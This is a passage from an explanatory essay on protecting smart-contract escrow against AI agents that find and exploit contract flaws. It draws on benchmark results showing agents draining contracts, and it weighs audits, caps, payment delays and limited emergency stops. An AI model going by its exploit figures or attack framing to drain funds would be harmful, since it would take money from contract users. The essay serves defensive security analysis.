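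A simple swap needs no outside prices, so it avoids the second problem. A contract for the three months of updates still has that problem, because it has to rely on an evaluator to report whether B delivered. If B corrupts the evaluator, even a fully proven contract will pay B for nothing.

Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between a contract's complexity and the amount their agents stole, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. Simple code therefore doesn't reduce the loss once a flaw exists. Simple contracts may still be broken less often, but the benchmark can't test this because it includes only contracts that attackers had broken.

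### Does the attacker or the defender gain more?

Better models help people who check contracts as well as people who attack them. A defender can start earlier, before anyone has deposited money, and can use the same model as the attacker. Suppose one run of that model has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. If the defender runs it ten times and fixes whatever it finds, the flaw survives with probability

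(1 − 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 3%

At GPT-5's cost per contract, ten runs come to about $12.

This assumes that the runs are independent and that B has no better model. If B's model can find a flaw that the defender's model always misses, running the weaker model more often won't help. Models do have such blind spots. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, no agent found the flaws behind four of the 22 real thefts. On another task, Claude Opus 4.6 marked part of the code as secure when it contained a serious flaw.

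EVMbench's launch scores seem to favour attackers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* lists the best results as 72% for exploiting flaws, 45.6% for finding them and 41.5% for fixing them. The gap partly reflects the choice of tasks, because the exploit score comes from a smaller set of them. OpenAI also points to the instructions, since an attacking agent is told to continue until the money is gone, while an auditing agent sometimes stops after finding one flaw.

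A defender has to find every flaw in a contract, because an attacker needs only one. If a contract has three flaws and an audit has a 45.6% chance of finding each one, it finds all three only about 9% of the time (0.456³ ≈ 0.09). Repair is less of an obstacle than the scores suggest. Peng and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws when it was told which mechanism was broken. A model that gets better at finding flaws should therefore get better at removing them.

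Peng and colleagues recommend AI scans as a first filter, followed by a human audit. The scans reliably catch familiar mistakes such as missing access controls. A clean scan is weaker evidence that the escrow is safe, as it was when A wanted to know whether B had hidden a trap in a contract.

An audit also goes out of date. Developers often can't change a contract once it is running, but B can switch to a new model whenever one comes out. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount models could steal from the contracts hacked in 2025 had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year. At that rate, the amount would grow almost fivefold during a three-month contract (2^(3/1.3) ≈ 5). They expect the trend to slow. Even so, the small firm should have someone repeat the audit after each major model release, and A should keep the right to withdraw.

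If both sides have equally good models, the defender has the advantage, because it can fix the code before B has anything to steal. B gains the advantage if the competitor can use a stronger model, including a private one, or can spend far more on searching. The small firm can narrow this gap by using a contract that many others use and sharing the cost of audits by the best models available. But a popular contract attracts more attackers because it holds more money.

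### Caps, delays and emergency stops

The small firm can also prepare for both the audit and the proof missing something. If each trade has its own contract holding at most $2,000, B can steal only $2,000 from A. But if 5,000 trades use copies of the same code, a single flaw exposes up to $10 million to attackers in general. In one SCONE-bench case, GPT-5 took $1.12 million by exploiting a flaw, while Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million using the same flaw, mostly because it attacked more of the places where the flaw appeared. Whoever runs the service should therefore limit the total held under each version of the code.

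A delay before payment gives people time to react. At Binance, the theft began at about 4:20 p.m. New York time, and stablecoin issuers had started freezing the stolen money by 5:14. In the meantime, Chainalysis reports, the thieves spent nearly 20 minutes exchanging $325 million in stablecoins for ether, which no issuer can freeze. They received only $285 million, so they gave up 12% to move faster. Binance might have stopped the withdrawals if they had taken an hour to go through and someone had noticed them at once.

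Such a delay costs little in an ordinary trade. If B waits a day for its $2,000, it loses about 55 cents in interest at 10% a year. But a delay helps only if someone is watching and has the power to act.

B can also abuse this emergency stop. If B obtains the key that controls it, B can freeze A's money at an awkward time. If a stop ends with a refund to both sides, whoever holds the key also has a free option to cancel the trade. The key should therefore go to someone with no stake in the trade, and it should only be able to pause payments for a fixed number of days, never send money to a new account. A thief could then delay A's trade but couldn't take the deposit.

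The same idea can limit the damage from other stolen keys. Trail of Bits, a security company, argues that exchanges can write contracts that keep customers' assets safe even if an attacker has compromised the signing keys. For example, a contract could pay only accounts that its owner had listed several days earlier. A thief who tried to add an account would have to wait, and the owner could use a separate key to cancel the change in the meantime.

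### Schneier's objection

Delays and stops bring people back into a system that was supposed to work without them. *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (Schneier, 2025), a comment on SCONE-bench, holds that people should never have been removed. It repeats Schneier's long-held view that smart contracts are "a dumb idea" and that "a human process is actually a security feature".

There is a good case for letting people stop or reverse escrow payments. A contract carries out any instruction its code allows, even one that sends every deposit to an account created that morning. A bank clerk might find this strange and call the customer, and a court can order someone to return the money. The thefts of 2026 provide some support. People froze part of the money stolen from Binance, and most of the bitcoin stolen from Liquid Network came back after the hackers contacted its developer.

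But the thieves who stole from Bybit and Binance got in partly by deceiving people or exploiting the access people had. A stronger B would probably be better at this too, and the power to approve any payment makes an employee a more valuable target. Human review also costs far more than a purchase of a few cents, and it gives the competitor someone to argue with. The small firm wanted an escrow program partly because B can't talk a program into changing the rules.

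The firm can get much of the benefit of human judgement without letting anyone redirect money. For large trades, the program could announce each payment a day in advance, and a person could pause it but not increase it or change the recipient. If B deceived that person, it could at most get an honest payment delayed or a suspicious one allowed through, and the suspicious one would have gone through anyway with no person there.
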